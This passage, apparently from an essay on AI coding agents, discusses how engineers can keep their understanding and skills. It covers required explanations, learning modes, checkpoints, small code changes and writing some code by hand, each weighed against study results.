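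Requiring explanations added about 16 minutes to a 48-minute job, and 72% of the people who had to give them at first described the requirement as annoying or an obstacle. A second AI checked the explanations, which was probably essential, because 62% of those it rejected only repeated the prompt or the names in the code. Without this check, many people would have satisfied the requirement without learning anything.

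People may not have to give up delegation to benefit from explanations. In the essay-writing experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 27% of AI users had the AI both explain things and write for them. They scored higher than the students without AI, both immediately and a week later. These users chose for themselves how to use AI, and essays aren't code, but the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to explore and then delegate.

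A team can use the same idea by having juniors explain code they have already merged. This is less disruptive than holding up every change, but it comes too late to stop a fault from being merged. Suppose a junior merges ten changes a week and each conversation takes a senior engineer 15 minutes. Discussing all ten takes two and a half hours a week. Discussing one picked at random takes 15 minutes and still gives the junior a reason to understand all ten. The senior should ask about causes, such as what the program does if the bank never replies, because saying what each function is called shows very little understanding.

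The React result supports this only indirectly, because those learners explained code before using it. Exam scores did not change significantly in the introductory course that used code interviews, so there is no good evidence yet that such conversations close the gaps they reveal.

### Learning modes

Some tools can deliberately leave part of the work to the engineer. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a Learning style for Claude Code in which the agent writes the routine code. When it reaches a design decision, such as how to handle errors, it leaves a few lines for the engineer to write, explains what to consider, and waits. In the Proactive style, the agent makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions instead of stopping to ask. An engineer can therefore move part of the way from implementer mode to co-developer mode by changing one setting.

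In the refund project, the Learning style might have her write the lines that divide a refund between voucher and card, the rule that matters most, while the agent handles the screen. But the agent decides which choices to leave to her. If it treats the exchange rate as routine, she will never see that choice. The style is also only an instruction, so the model isn't guaranteed to pause for her. The style's longer responses cost more, and she can't leave the agent running overnight.

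Anthropic gives no figures on whether people learn more this way. ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning also use questions and hints, and *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that such features had not yet been systematically evaluated in live classrooms. The most relevant trial was in Turkish high schools, where giving hints avoided the harm to exam scores but didn't raise them.

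Teams that try a learning mode should test people without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got earlier access to two AI interfaces for learning mathematical proofs scored better on homework while they had the help. The researchers detected no advantage on the next exam, which students took without AI.

### Checkpoints and small changes

A checkpoint makes the agent stop at an important decision, as it did when it found the dispute notices. One respondent to the survey by Ververs and colleagues liked to delegate whole tasks but wanted the agent to present its evidence, its assumptions and "a small number of material decisions" along the way. The same person complained about agents that ask questions they could answer by reading the project's files.

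This shows that people want checkpoints, but it doesn't show that checkpoints work. The Upwork experiment gives some support, but its agents did better when they asked questions before coding, so checkpoints should catch what the exploration missed rather than replace it. The experiment also measured the software and not the people, and an engineer who answers "yes" to four questions in a row has probably learned little.

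The main drawback is waiting. If the agent stops with a question at six in the evening, it does no work overnight. An engineer can reduce the delay by telling it to continue with any part that doesn't depend on the answer, and to stop only for choices that are costly or hard to reverse, such as those involving payments or deleting data.

Small changes limit how much an engineer has to understand at once. The evidence that they help is only suggestive, because the developers who worked in steps and the students who accepted edits file by file chose to work that way.

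Smaller changes also create more reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how developers cope when both the number and the size of pull requests strain their attention. In its survey, 57% said they concentrate on certain concerns within a change, 40% sort their review queue by factors such as risk, and 34% set aside more time. Splitting a 900-line change into six of 150 lines could reduce the strain from size but add to the strain from number. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to recall the context each time, six reviews take 50 minutes more than one, which is reasonable for payment code but wasteful for a page of help text.

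Each code change should cover a whole decision. A change that contains the whole refund calculation and its tests is easier to judge than three smaller ones that each contain part of it, because the reviewer can follow a single order from start to finish. If the agent splits the work, as many users now prefer, the engineer should check that it hasn't put a lock in one change and the code that needs it in another.

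### Writing some code by hand

Of these measures, writing code by hand has the best evidence, though most of it comes from learners. In an experiment by Bergh and Vassar, 85% of the students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their program straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. Of the ChatGPT users, 41% couldn't recall any line. Engineers rarely need to recite their code, but the students without AI also did better on the wider quiz. In a study by Oertel and colleagues, participants did better at finding planted changes in handwritten code.

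Writing the code has to involve some thought. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had one group type over each line of the AI's solution while reading about its purpose. This took over 70% longer than receiving the code, and one student called it "extremely annoying". In the Trio experiment, the developers who copied out the AI's code by hand gained nothing noticeable either.

These trials don't show how much practice an experienced engineer needs to keep a skill. Half a day a week would be a guess, and it would take a tenth of her working time. She can get more from that time by choosing work that exercises the skills she would need to catch an agent's mistakes. For example, diagnosing why two refunds overlapped is better practice than building another support screen, even if the screen is more relaxing. She could also take a fault that an agent has already repaired, find the cause without looking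 at the repair, and then compare her diagnosis with the agent's fix. Customers would already have the fix, so the practice would take only her time.

An engineer who wants to do some work without an agent may need her manager's agreement. One respondent in the survey by Ververs and colleagues wanted to work alone some of the time to stay able to judge what an agent produces, "without being judged for working slower". If a company measures productivity by merged changes, an engineer who spends Friday morning with a debugger will look less productive than a colleague running three agents.
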